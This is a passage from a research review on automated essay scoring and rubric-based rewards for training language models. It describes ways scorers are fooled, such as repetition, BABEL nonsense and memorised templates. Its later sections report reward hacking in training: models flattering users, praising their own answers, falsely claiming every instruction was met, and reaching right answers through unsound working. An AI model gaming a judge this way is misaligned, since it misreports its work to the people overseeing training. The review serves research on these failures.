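| Grammar, usage, mechanics and style | Errors that software can detect, such as sentence fragments and misspellings, plus repeated words and overlong or very short sentences |
| Topic | Similarity of the vocabulary to that of graded essays on the same prompt |

A computer measures these features in thousands of essays that people have already scored. Linear regression then finds the weights that best predict the human scores:

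score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Each x is a feature and each b is its weight. A rubric reward with explicit aggregation also adds up weighted items, but its items are judgments about what an answer contains, while e-rater's features are mostly counts. The rubric's author also chooses the weights, whereas e-rater's are fitted to past scores.

Length enters this formula in several ways. Organization and development together come close to measuring it, because the number of parts in an essay multiplied by their average length is roughly its word count. Perelman reports that two ETS researchers, Attali and Powers, found the link so strong that they could replace both features with a word count. Attali and Burstein themselves observe that a scorer using only length could agree with human markers almost as well as the markers agree with one another, but would clearly not be valid.

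An invented case shows why the method works on honest essays. Suppose the regression gives

score = 1 + 0.5 × (hundreds of words)

A regression that scores essays by length gives a 400-word essay 3 and an 800-word essay 5. Human markers broadly agree, because a student who can write 800 words in half an hour usually has more to say. But a student who writes 400 words and pastes them in a second time also gets 5. Length predicts quality only when students reach it by writing more, and the developers could not have learned this from the regression because nobody in the original sample had pasted in the same text twice.

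E-rater predicts human markers' scores very well on ordinary test essays. In a study that ETS summarizes, Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani compared scores on essays from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which American graduate schools use for admissions. On the task that asks for an opinion on a general issue, the scores of two human markers correlated at 0.74, while those of a human marker and e-rater correlated at 0.79.

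The same study tested whether e-rater did better with a separate model for each prompt. These models had their own weights and two extra features that compared an essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the prompt. The correlation rose by only 0.01 on the GRE issue task and the TOEFL task, and by 0.03 on a GRE task in which students evaluate an argument. ETS concluded that human scores on these tests depended little on content. Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023) cite a similar result for Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater, where content explained 1% to 6% of the variation in scores.

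This is not evidence against prompt-specific rubrics. The prompt-specific version of e-rater looked for words that good essays on the topic tend to use, and nobody had written down what a good answer should contain. The human markers also applied general standards. According to *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* (2013), a statement from the National Council of Teachers of English, markers whose scores are the benchmark for software may even be told not to judge whether an essay's information is accurate. A regression that reproduces such scores perfectly would not reward accuracy either.

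### Experts try to trick e-rater

ETS staff were among the first to test how e-rater handled essays written to fool it, in *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001). According to ETS's summary, 27 people took part, including linguistics professors, students and the company's own writing assessment specialists. They received a description of how e-rater worked, including particular cue words it searched for. For each of two GRE prompts, they had to write one essay that would score higher than it deserved and one that would score lower. Two trained readers who did not know each writer's aim graded the essays, and the researchers compared the readers' average score with e-rater's.

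The participants wrote 63 essays. They aimed for too high a score on 30 and too low a score on 24, and made no prediction for the other nine. E-rater scored 26 of the 30 higher than the readers did, but only 10 of the 24 lower, so inflating a score was much easier than depressing one.

Of the 30 essays, 26 gained points, but six of those gained only half a point on the six-point scale, the smallest possible gap when two whole-number grades are averaged. Twenty gained a point or more, and three of those gained at least three points. The two readers' scores correlated at 0.82 with each other but at only 0.42 and 0.37 with e-rater's, far below the level that later versions reached on ordinary essays. Some of that gap may be due to the software's age, and some to people trying to break it.

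Repetition was the most effective trick. One writer pasted in the same paragraphs several times. Another varied the first sentence of each copy, swapped a few key words and reordered the rest. Other writers rambled or missed the point while using relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. According to NCTE's summary, some writers earned a 6 by repeating key phrases from the question and agreeing with the argument they were supposed to analyse. E-rater scored some essays too low, including ones with subtle transitions or frequent literary allusions.

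ETS responded by having later versions of e-rater flag repetitive essays, which go to human markers without an e-rater score. This became the usual pattern, in which someone finds a trick and the developers add a check for it.

### Measuring susceptibility by altering real answers

Inviting experts to cheat shows how a scorer can be fooled, but the exercise is hard to repeat for every new scorer. Two studies from 2014 automated the test, and *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2018) summarizes both.

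Bejar and colleagues at ETS studied "construct-irrelevant response strategies", which raise a score without showing more of the ability the test is supposed to measure. To simulate a student who memorizes a list of impressive synonyms, they used a program to replace up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays, chosen at random, with longer, rarer ones. Between 80% and 90% of the essays kept the same e-rater score.

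Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay, which is a fair criticism because a determined student could change many more. The name of one of e-rater's vocabulary features, NWF_MEDIAN, suggests that it uses the median rarity of an essay's words, and a median hardly moves when 5% of the words change. The experiment shows that using a few rare words gains little, but it doesn't show what using many would do.

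Higgins and Heilman turned the procedure into a general measure of susceptibility. They took real answers, altered each one in the way a student might, scored both versions and recorded the difference. For a scorer s, an alteration T and a set of N answers x₁ to x_N, the average change is

change = [(s(T(x₁)) − s(x₁)) + … + (s(T(x_N)) − s(x_N))] / N

Higgins and Heilman tested three open-source systems that had done best in a public competition for scoring short answers. They altered answers to measure the effects of length, words copied from the question and general academic vocabulary. Some of these simple tricks had large effects, and the effects differed greatly between systems. They concluded that one could not estimate a system's susceptibility from its design alone, so each system has to be tested.

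Interpreting the measure also requires knowing how much the alteration changed the real quality of the answer. A 0.5-point gain would be correct if the new sentence contained a good argument, and an unchanged score would be wrong if the alteration had ruined the essay. Where possible, researchers therefore have people grade both versions too, and compare the change in their grades with the change in the automated score.

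### Nonsense that scores 6 out of 6

Defenders of automated scoring often replied that expert writers could fool the software but students could not. To test this claim, Perelman and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator (BABEL) in 2014. It takes up to three keywords and produces an essay of grammatical-looking gibberish, full of long, rare words. One essay begins, "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind."

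The team met once a week and had a working program after four weeks. They based it largely on Attali and Burstein's published description of e-rater's features. The program's essays received high scores from all four scoring systems the team could access.

Perelman submitted pairs of BABEL essays to an ETS website where students could pay to practise for the GRE and have e-rater score their work. *BABEL Generator* lists 38 scores with the length of each essay. Four essays received a 4, eighteen a 5 and sixteen the top score of 6. Feedback on such essays included the comment "articulates a clear and insightful position on the issue". The table groups these 38 scores by essay length.

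| Length in words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–536 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 558–858 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 896–946 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 955–998 | 21 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

Nobody can say how much of the benefit of length in students' essays comes from having more ideas. The generated essays contain no ideas at any length, so their rise in score from 4 to 6 can't reflect better content. Perelman made the longest ones by generating two essays from the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together. The method failed only when an essay of 1,071 words exceeded the length limit and received a 0.

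ETS originally set the limit at 800 words, but found that most of the essays this excluded had between 800 and 1,000 words, and that many of those had earned a 6. It raised the limit to 1,000 so as not to exclude good work. The change was sensible for honest essays, but it also allowed BABEL's essays to be 200 words longer.

### A detector for BABEL, and the objection to it

Cahill and colleagues, two of them at ETS, studied the problem on a much larger scale, generating 106,239 BABEL essays on 100 prompts from three tests. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and did not flag any as suspicious. A 2016 version, with new measures of coherence and grammaticality, scored many of them lower, though still far too high. On one task, which asks students to compare two sources, the scores did not fall.

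They then trained a classifier to tell BABEL essays from honest ones using the features e-rater uses for scoring. It made no mistakes on 41,260 essays held back for testing, and it flagged 90 of 434,656 essays from real tests. (The abstract gives 76, which is the total for one of the five tasks.) Human markers had given all but one of the flagged essays the lowest grade or judged them impossible to score.

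E-rater could give high marks to BABEL essays even though its own features easily identify them. On the measure of vocabulary sophistication, BABEL and honest essays did not overlap on any of the five tasks. Cahill and colleagues explain that e-rater uses the value of each feature without checking whether that value is normal. In a linear formula with a positive weight on rare words, more rare words always add points, even far beyond the range found in the essays used to fit the weights. The classifier could learn that such extreme values indicate nonsense because its training data included BABEL essays.

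Perelman called the detector for BABEL essays a solution to a problem that does not exist, because no student can run BABEL in an exam hall. BABEL showed that e-rater ignores meaning, and detecting BABEL's output does not change that. A student who pads paragraphs and memorizes long words would get past the detector and still gain marks. Perelman also notes that the improved e-rater still gave a score of 5 to about three-quarters of the BABEL essays on a test for trainee teachers.

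Cahill and colleagues concede that students are unlikely to write text like BABEL's, and that an essay mixing some nonsense with reasonable prose would be harder to catch. To find a more general method, they measured how closely the words in an essay relate to one another in meaning. BABEL essays scored lower on this measure on average for every task, but on the task that compares two sources, their scores overlapped considerably with those of honest essays. Perelman is right that a detector's perfect accuracy on one generator's output is little evidence of how the scorer would handle another strategy. But the detector does stop an exploit that anyone could try on an unsupervised practice site.

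Perelman and ETS also differ over how much e-rater mattered in the real GRE. Perelman says that it provided half of the final score, and he quotes an ETS web page according to which the human and machine scores are averaged when they closely agree. According to ETS's compendium of GRE research, e-rater only checks the human score, and a second person grades the essay if the two scores differ by more than half a point. Either way, a human marker would see a BABEL essay and reject it. But milder padding that adds half a point to the machine's score may not trigger a second reading, and it would count towards the final score if ETS averages the two.

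### Neural scorers and altered essays

By the late 2010s, researchers had largely moved from hand-picked features to neural networks that learn directly from essays and their scores. In *Calling Out Bluff*, Singla, Bhatia and colleagues (2020) asked whether this change had solved the problem. They tested five scorers, one based on features and four on neural networks. For the test, they took a public collection of essays by American high-school students on eight prompts and altered the essays in 15 ways.

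Some alterations added material such as song lyrics, lines from politicians' speeches, false statements or irrelevant sentences from Wikipedia. One example adds two sentences about fireworks to an essay about a cyclist struggling in the heat. Other alterations deleted sentences, shuffled them or damaged the grammar, and one replaced the whole essay with BABEL output. The additions and deletions were made at the start, middle or end of an essay and changed its length by 10% to 25%.

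People who graded the altered essays lowered their scores by about 3 to 4 points on a ten-point scale. The automated scorers lowered theirs by no more than 2 points, and on some tests raised them by up to 1. Adding unrelated material increased the automated scores on average. Singla and colleagues call the scorers' failure to react to the changes overstability.

All of these systems had scored well on the field's usual measure, quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. Researchers calculate it on honest essays, and some systems had matched or beaten the agreement between human markers. Neural networks had improved the fit to human scores without learning much about what would make a human lower a score, because students rarely insert song lyrics into training essays.

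One limitation is that nobody designed these alterations to raise scores, and a student gains little from a trick that leaves the score unchanged. But a scorer that doesn't penalize an essay when a quarter of it is irrelevant also won't penalize a student who adds that much irrelevant material to make the essay longer.

### Templates with gaps to fill

The tricks students actually use are more ordinary than BABEL. When ETS compared e-rater with human markers across countries, e-rater scored GRE issue essays from China up to 0.60 standard deviations higher than the humans did. ETS researchers suggested, but did not test, that coaching schools there might be responsible, because they have students memorize long passages to reproduce in the exam. A human marker who noticed that a passage was slightly off topic would give it a low grade, while e-rater would reward its clean grammar and good structure.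 Coaching can't explain every gap, because e-rater also scored African American test takers' argument essays up to 0.18 standard deviations lower than human markers did.

Memorizing whole essays becomes impractical when a test draws on hundreds of prompts. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes a workaround that spread among people taking the Pearson Test of English, whose results can affect jobs, university places and residency. They memorize one long text with gaps and fill them with a few words from the question. In a typical template, the writer claims there has been a "colossal upsurge" in the number of people who believe something, disagrees with them, and praises the benefits of something else, all in wording that doesn't depend on the topic. Websites, influencers and test-preparation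 companies promote such templates as a way to get a high score.

A template gives an essay the features that scorers reward, including advanced vocabulary, linking phrases, varied sentences and few errors. Unlike BABEL output, it also makes sense. Human markers also find it hard to tell whether an essay uses a template. In one exercise, two readings of 4,000 essays agreed on this 77% of the time, for a kappa of only 0.45. Markers tend to give a template the benefit of the doubt when they first see it and recognize it only after seeing nearly the same wording several times.

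Samant and colleagues' detector compares short runs of words in an essay with the prompt and a list of known templates, allowing for small differences. It then counts the words that match neither, and a classifier uses these counts to predict whether the student relied heavily on a template. On 106 test essays, it flagged 32 of the 55 that human markers had labelled as heavily templated, with no false positives. The developers had chosen to miss some cheats rather than accuse honest students. With so few essays, though, the true false-positive rate could be noticeably above zero.

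After Pearson put the detector into use, the share of essays it flagged jumped with each new release and then declined over the following months. The company suspected that students had switched templates, and found forum posts and videos saying that the "algorithm had changed". It updated its list, detection rose again, and the cycle repeated. Pearson has not published the percentages, so readers can't tell how large the changes were.

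More of the online videos also now tell students that a template alone won't earn a high score, and that they must address the prompt, fill the gaps with more than single words, and check their grammar. The detector never caught every template, but it made templates harder to use successfully, so real writing became more attractive by comparison.

### Scorers built from language models

Language models can respond to what an essay says, so the oldest tricks should work less well on scorers built from them. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, examined this in a scoring system from their own company, Acuity Insights. The system scores a test that asks students how they would respond to a difficult situation, such as two friends arguing over how to run a group project. The test is meant to measure skills such as collaboration, so spelling and style should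 not affect the score.

In this system, a language model checks each answer for particular features, such as a suggestion for resolving the conflict. A regression fitted to human ratings then combines the results into a score from 1 to 5. The system is fairly similar to a rubric reward with explicit aggregation, though its weights are fitted. Walsh and Ivan added different kinds of text to each of 545 answers of varying quality and had the system score them again.

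| Text added | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 |
| A second copy of the answer | 107.4 | 2.82 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 61.6 | 3.09 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 95.7 | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence promising a respectful approach | 66.0 | 3.28 |

Repetition, which beat e-rater in 2001, now lowers the score. This change is recent. Walsh and Ivan cite a study by Ravindran and Choi in which duplicating an answer raised its score by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. The scorer in that study was based on a transformer, the type of neural network that underlies language models. Repeating the question no longer helps either, even when it makes the answer 77% longer. The system heavily penalized off-topic answers, and more sophisticated writing made little difference to the score. Random spelling errors had almost no effect until they reached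 about 35% of the characters, by which point a human reader would struggle to follow the text.

The stock sentence, which states that the student would act in a "respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner", still adds 0.17 points on average. The standard deviation of scores also fell from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weak answers gained more than strong ones. Walsh and Ivan point out that this sentence, unlike the others, does add some meaning, and a student who sincerely intends to be respectful deserves some credit. But the sentence asserts the quality that the test is meant to measure without giving evidence of it, and students memorize such lines and use them in any scenario.

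The results come from one system on one kind of test, in a study carried out by the company that sells the system. Its resistance to padding may owe as much to its design as to its language model, because the model checks for specific behaviours instead of grading the answer as a whole. Wolfe notes that judges that rate whole answers have tended to favour longer ones. Walsh and Ivan also tried less hard to beat the scorer than people did in the earlier experiments. They chose four additions in advance and tested each once, whereas Powers's experts knew how the scorer worked and wrote to beat it, and template sellers keep revising their templates until they score well again. Nobody has yet reported how this system scores an answer that combines several stock sentences, each aimed at a different behaviour that the model checks for.

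## Do prompt-specific rubrics train better models than the rewards they replace?

In most published comparisons, training with prompt-specific rubrics produces better models than training with the rewards they replace, though the size of the advantage depends on who writes the rubric and how the result is graded. In the most informative experiments, the same model is trained on the same prompts and only the reward changes.

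### Five rewards for the same medical questions

Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight Alibaba model with about 7 billion parameters, on HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. In every run, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini graded answers from 1 to 10, but the information it was given varied. In the simplest version, it was given only the question and the answer. In another, it was also given a reference answer. In the rubric runs, it was given the prompt's whole rubric before grading, a method called implicit aggregation. The test scores measure how well the trained models met the criteria that physicians wrote for the test prompts.

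| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Single score from the judge | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The best rubrics beat the single score by 12 points. They also beat direct comparison with a reference answer by about 4 points, even though they were derived from reference answers. One plausible reason is that a judge comparing two texts may mark down a good answer for being organized differently, while a judge using a rubric only checks whether particular points are there. The 4-point lead almost disappeared when Gunjal and colleagues trained on the 20,000 prompts of RaR-Medicine instead, where the comparison reached 31.6% and the rubrics 31.9%.

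The gap between physicians' rubrics and model-written ones is too small to mean much. In a separate set of runs, model-written rubrics of the same kind scored 37.2%, so scores can differ by about a point from run to run. The small gap is still good news for anyone who can't pay physicians to write thousands of rubrics.

### Tests that the training judge did not grade

GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward and also graded the HealthBench test. The rubric-trained policy was therefore trained and tested on checklists scored by the same judge. The test's prompts and criteria were new, so the policy could not have memorized what to include. But a general habit that raises this judge's scores, such as mentioning every possible complication, would have carried over. The policy trained on single scores had the same judge but no training on checklists.

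GPQA Diamond avoids this problem. It has 198 difficult science questions with four options each, and answers are scored only by which option the model picks. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 science prompts and ran the test four times. The model scored 30.3% before training, 34.1% after training on single scores and 36.6% after training on rubrics written by GPT-4o. The 7% relative gain of rubrics over single scores amounts to about five questions. Training on comparisons with a reference answer gave a slightly higher score, 37.8%. With so few questions, chance alone could produce gaps of this size. GPQA also can't show whether rubrics improve the open-ended writing they were designed for, because it scores only the chosen option.

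In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine-learning experts compared research plans from a model before and after rubric training. They preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of their judgments and rated them 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 before training. No judge model was involved in these ratings. This comparison shows that rubric training helped, but not whether it helped more than another reward would have.

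*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) comes closer to a full test. In its experiments on a system that retrieves documents and answers from them, only the reward differed between runs. The gains from an expert-derived rubric held up when two judges graded the answers without a rubric. One of these judges came from a different model family than the training judge.

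The same experiment suggests that rubrics help by giving the policy both finer scores and criteria worth optimizing. With a sparse reward, which few answers earn, only about 6.5% of GRPO groups contained a difference between answers that the policy could learn from. A reward built from retrieval signals alone fixed that shortage but not the policy's performance on the task. Only the version with the expert rubric improved retrieval at both depths tested.

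### Does each prompt need its own rubric?

Unlike a single score, a prompt-specific rubric splits the judgment into parts and supplies facts about the question. The general rubric has parts but no such facts, so comparing it with the other two separates the effects of these differences.

Training on RaR-Medicine with Gunjal and colleagues' four-line general rubric produced a score of 24.7%, no better than the 24.9% from using a single score as the reward. Prompt-specific rubrics with the same explicit aggregation reached 29.8% when GPT-4o wrote them, but only 25.6% when OpenAI's smaller o3-mini did. When the training prompts came from HealthBench, training with the general rubric produced 29.0%, against 37.2% for full prompt-specific rubrics. The general rubric doesn't include the facts a correct answer needs, which probably explains much of the gap.

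The gap is much smaller in *ARES* (2026), which used the same dataset and GRPO set-up for every reward. Average benchmark scores were 49.5 with a judge that had no rubric, 51.8 with a general rubric and 52.7 with question-specific rubrics. The general rubric achieved over two-thirds of the gain at almost no cost. *ARES* suggests that general rubrics can compete when broad qualities are enough to tell good answers from bad, which is less likely for a question about a drug dose than for everyday advice.

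Even a weak model can write useful rubrics, at least as measured by HealthBench. Gunjal and colleagues had several models write rubrics without reference answers. Training on rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, no larger than the model being trained, led to a HealthBench score of 31.9%, compared with 34.2% for GPT-4o's rubrics. These scores fit two explanations. Breaking a judgment into parts may help even when the parts are mediocre, or training on almost any checklist may prepare a model for a test graded by checklist.

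Rubrics might help small judge models most, since these have the least subject knowledge. To test this, Gunjal and colleagues took 3,027 expert-approved health answers and had OpenAI's o3 make a subtly worse version of each. With a rubric, judges more often rated the better answer higher, and the smallest judges improved most, although this pattern is less consistent in training.

| Judge during training | Single score | Rubric |
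|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 22.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 24.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 25.4% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% |

The smallest judge gained the most, but the next smallest gained almost nothing, so the trend depends largely on one model. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained a newer Qwen model on the same medical and science data with five judges. Scores varied widely with the choice of judge alone, so a result from one judge may not hold for another.

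### Telling excellent answers from good ones

Gunjal and colleagues trained for 300 steps. Longer training is a harder test, because over-optimization takes time to appear. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that it comes mainly from a reward's mistakes among the best answers. Their starting point is a standard result about the policy that best balances reward against drift from the original model:

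new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

Here r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty on drift, so a smaller β means more optimization. Suppose rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 before training. At β = 0.5, the top tenth of answers receives 21% of the new policy's probability and the bottom half receives 27%. At β = 0.1, the top tenth receives 63% and the bottom half less than 1%. A reward that misranks bad answers then does almost no damage, because the policy hardly ever writes them, but mistakes among the top answers affect most of what it writes.

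This can reproduce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured. For example, a proxy reward might rank the worse half of answers correctly but reverse the order of the better half. True quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, averages 0.50 before training and rises to about 0.63 at β = 0.2, as the policy produces fewer bad answers. With further optimization, the policy concentrates on the answers the proxy ranks highest, which are only middling, and quality falls back towards 0.50. Zhang and colleagues calculate that in the opposite case, where the proxy ranks only the top 10% of answers correctly, training soon comes close to the best achievable result.

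The theory assumes that two equally good answers always get the same proxy reward. Padding breaks this assumption because it can raise an answer's score without changing its quality. The theory therefore explains what happens when a reward confuses levels of quality, but it doesn't cover rewards for features unrelated to quality.

The most common problem with using rubrics to score strong answers is that the answers tie. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a girl with a cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes. Two strong answers both made the diagnosis, called it an emergency and recommended antibiotics, and both scored 18 out of 20. Only one called for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, but the rubric had no criterion for that.

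Their remedy is to rewrite the rubric until it separates such answers:

1. GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the prompt alone.
2. The current rubric scores a pool of answers from strong models, and the two highest-scoring answers go forward.
3. GPT-4.1 compares these two, identifies what distinguishes them, and adds, rewrites, splits or deletes criteria accordingly.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with the revised rubric.

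In the thrombosis example, the new rubric included a criterion for urgent imaging, and the scores became 25/27 and 22/27.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base with rubrics from different stages of this process, using the smaller GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. They then had GPT-4.1, without a rubric, compare the trained models' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. These are the results for health questions, with a learned preference model for comparison.

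| Reward during training | Wins against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned preference model | 26.8% | 30.4% |
| First rubric, no refinement | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Refined on one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| Refined on one pair from a stronger model | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Refined on four pairs from the stronger model | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Refined on four pairs from 16 strong models | 34.4% | 35.1% |

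The unrefined rubric did worse than the preference model it was supposed to replace, but the refined rubric did better. Extra data does not fully explain the improvement. When Zhang and colleagues also gave the preference model comparisons between a stronger model's answers, its win rate rose to 30.7% but its HealthBench score did not improve.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which answers won. The researchers chose this setup so that they could treat GPT-4.1's preferences as the ground truth, much as Gao and colleagues had done with their gold model. The win rates therefore show how well a rubric conveys GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench scores, which are based on physicians' criteria, are better evidence that the answers improved.

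In longer training runs on health and finance questions, models trained with the first rubric, or with one refined on a single pair, peaked early and then rapidly got worse on both measures. Models trained with repeatedly refined rubrics held their gains much longer, but they too eventually began to decline from over-optimization.

The rubrics' low accuracy helps explain why. On pairs of strong answers, the first rubric agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time, with ties counted as errors. The two most refined versions still agreed less than half the time, at 49.2% and 47.9%. The most common kind of revision, at 16.7% of the total, was to require explicit statements, justifications or declarations. Such requirements can distinguish between two honest answers, but a policy can also learn to produce the statements just to satisfy the rubric.

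### Checklists against learned reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea on everyday requests. For each of 130,000 instructions, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model read answers of varying quality, listed the ways they could fail, and turned these into weighted yes/no questions. The same model then scored new answers from 0 to 100 on each question, using the average of 25 scores. Where a program could check a requirement exactly, such as whether a given word appears, the score also included the program's result.

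The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each instruction, and the checklist was used to judge which was better. The model was then trained on these fixed pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO) rather than GRPO. Because it wrote no new answers during training, it had less opportunity to find weaknesses in the checklist than a model trained with GRPO would.

The first three benchmarks in the table measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two measure how often another model prefers its answers. Skywork is a leading learned reward model.

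| Source of the preferences | IFEval (strict) | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist improved results on all five benchmarks, although its gain on the strict version of IFEval was negligible. The cleanest comparison is with the same judge used without a checklist, because the number of attempts and the instructions were also the same. Without the checklist, that judge made the model worse on every benchmark. The paper's title overstates the result, however, because Skywork did better on general conversation. It led by a wide margin on AlpacaEval and still led after a correction for length. Checklists did best where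 the user had set out requirements, which are easy to turn into a list.

How the model wrote the checklist also mattered. Checklists written from the instruction alone gave a FollowBench score of 72.8 instead of 75.3. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that a model should study sample answers before writing criteria, as the designers of Lloyd-Jones's scoring guides did.

In some early runs, models trained to complete checklists sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, which Viswanathan and colleagues took as a sign of reward hacking. To correct this weakness in the prompt-specific criteria, they added one general criterion to every checklist and gave it the maximum weight. It required the answer to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material, and to suit the context.

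### Right answers with unsound working

Rubrics may be useful even in mathematics, where they seem least necessary because a program can check the final answer. That check ignores the working, so a model earns full reward for a correct answer it did not derive. Yuan, Mang and colleagues (2026) call one version of this a miracle step in *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. In one of their examples, a solution sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get −827, and on the next line gives the correct answer, 73.

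They suspected that the model was recalling answers from its earlier training. When they made it answer without working through the problem, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems where it had used miracle steps, compared with 63% of those where it had reached the right answer through other faulty reasoning. This is consistent with recall but doesn't prove it.

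Yuan and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point marking scheme for each problem. The schemes accept any valid method but require the steps to connect and the conditions to be checked. They trained a small model to apply the schemes as Gemini would, and used its marks as the reward for another small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They rewarded a second copy of Qwen3-4B-Base only for correct final answers. The table shows the number of flaws in solutions that reached the right answer.

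| Flaw | Final-answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Conditions not checked, such as dividing by a possible zero | 232 | 113 |
| Unproved assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Slips that do not affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps fell by 71%. Harmless slips became more common, probably because the rubric-trained model wrote out more of its working and so had more chances to make them. The researchers also gave each model 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The share solved at least once with sound working rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, or from about 8 problems to 19.

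Gemini wrote the rubrics and also judged whether the reasoning in each solution was sound, so the rubric-trained model could have learned what Gemini accepts without reasoning any better. Human annotators checked a sample of solutions. Of those Gemini had accepted, they rejected 1 of 253 from the rubric-trained model and 8 of 218 from the other model. Rubric training had not made Gemini more likely to accept unsound solutions.

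The 71% figure, however, shows a large drop only in flaws that the rubric can detect. The counts leave out flawed solutions to which Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, on the grounds that a rubric reward could not have corrected them. In a separate check of solutions with correct final answers, 17.6% of those that the small scoring model gave 10 out of 10 still had unsound working. Yuan and colleagues also never tested Gemini as a direct scorer without rubrics, because it would have cost too much, so part of the benefit may come from having a strong model behind the reward.

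*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* reports that its method beat training on checkable answers by an average of 7.0% in mathematics, 5.4% in physics and 8.4% in chemistry across 14 benchmarks. The method uses rubrics to guide the model towards new solutions as well as to score them, so the reward accounts for only part of the improvement. Yuan and colleagues found that rewarding only the final answer left a loophole, and that scoring the working against a rubric closed much of it.

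## How does a model in training exploit the judge that applies the rubric?

The judge that applies a rubric sometimes gives credit for things an answer doesn't contain, and training then reinforces the misleading answer as it would a good one. Developers first noticed this when odd phrases appeared in their models' writing. In 2026, researchers began counting the judge's mistakes and deliberately adding biases to judges to see when a policy would learn to exploit them.

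### Flattery, self-praise and claims of compliance

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model using more than 10,000 rubrics. In the early stages, which covered only a few abilities, the model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, and rewards spiked so sharply that further training achieved nothing. The researchers examined the answers with abnormally high rewards and built a filter to catch those in which the model flattered the user's question ("This is a great question") or praised its own answer ("The following content is a well-structured and comprehensive response").

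Huang and colleagues considered creative and empathetic tasks especially vulnerable. Under their rubric for such tasks, the judge checks whether an answer forms a genuine, empathetic connection with the user. A judge can mistake a compliment for that kind of warmth, but a compliment would do little to satisfy a criterion about a drug dose.

*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct version, which researchers at Meta saw while training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The model's answers began to include statements such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" The reward was 1 if the judge marked every criterion as met and 0 otherwise, so a sentence claiming that all the requirements were met was well suited to earning it. The stock sentence that raised scores in Walsh and Ivan's test of an essay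 scorer worked in a similar way, by asserting the quality that the scorer was meant to measure.

This fooled the judge more easily when the judge was poor. An untuned copy of Llama 4 Maverick matched human verdicts with an F1 score of 0.515, where 1 is perfect. After He and colleagues trained it on human verdicts, its score rose to 0.728, and they found it harder to fool. They give examples of the behaviour, but neither they nor Huang and colleagues say how common it was.

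Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, did count such answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and several rubric-based judges. One of these, Rubric-ARM, uses a rubric to pick the better of two answers. The table compares the policy before and after training with that judge. IFEval and MulDimIF test instruction following, while Arena-Hard uses another model to compare whole answers.

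| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval answers ending in a summary or self-assessment | 10 of 541 | 133 of 541 |
| Those that explicitly claim compliance | 1 | 56 |
| IFEval, strict scoring | 72.1% | 63.4% |
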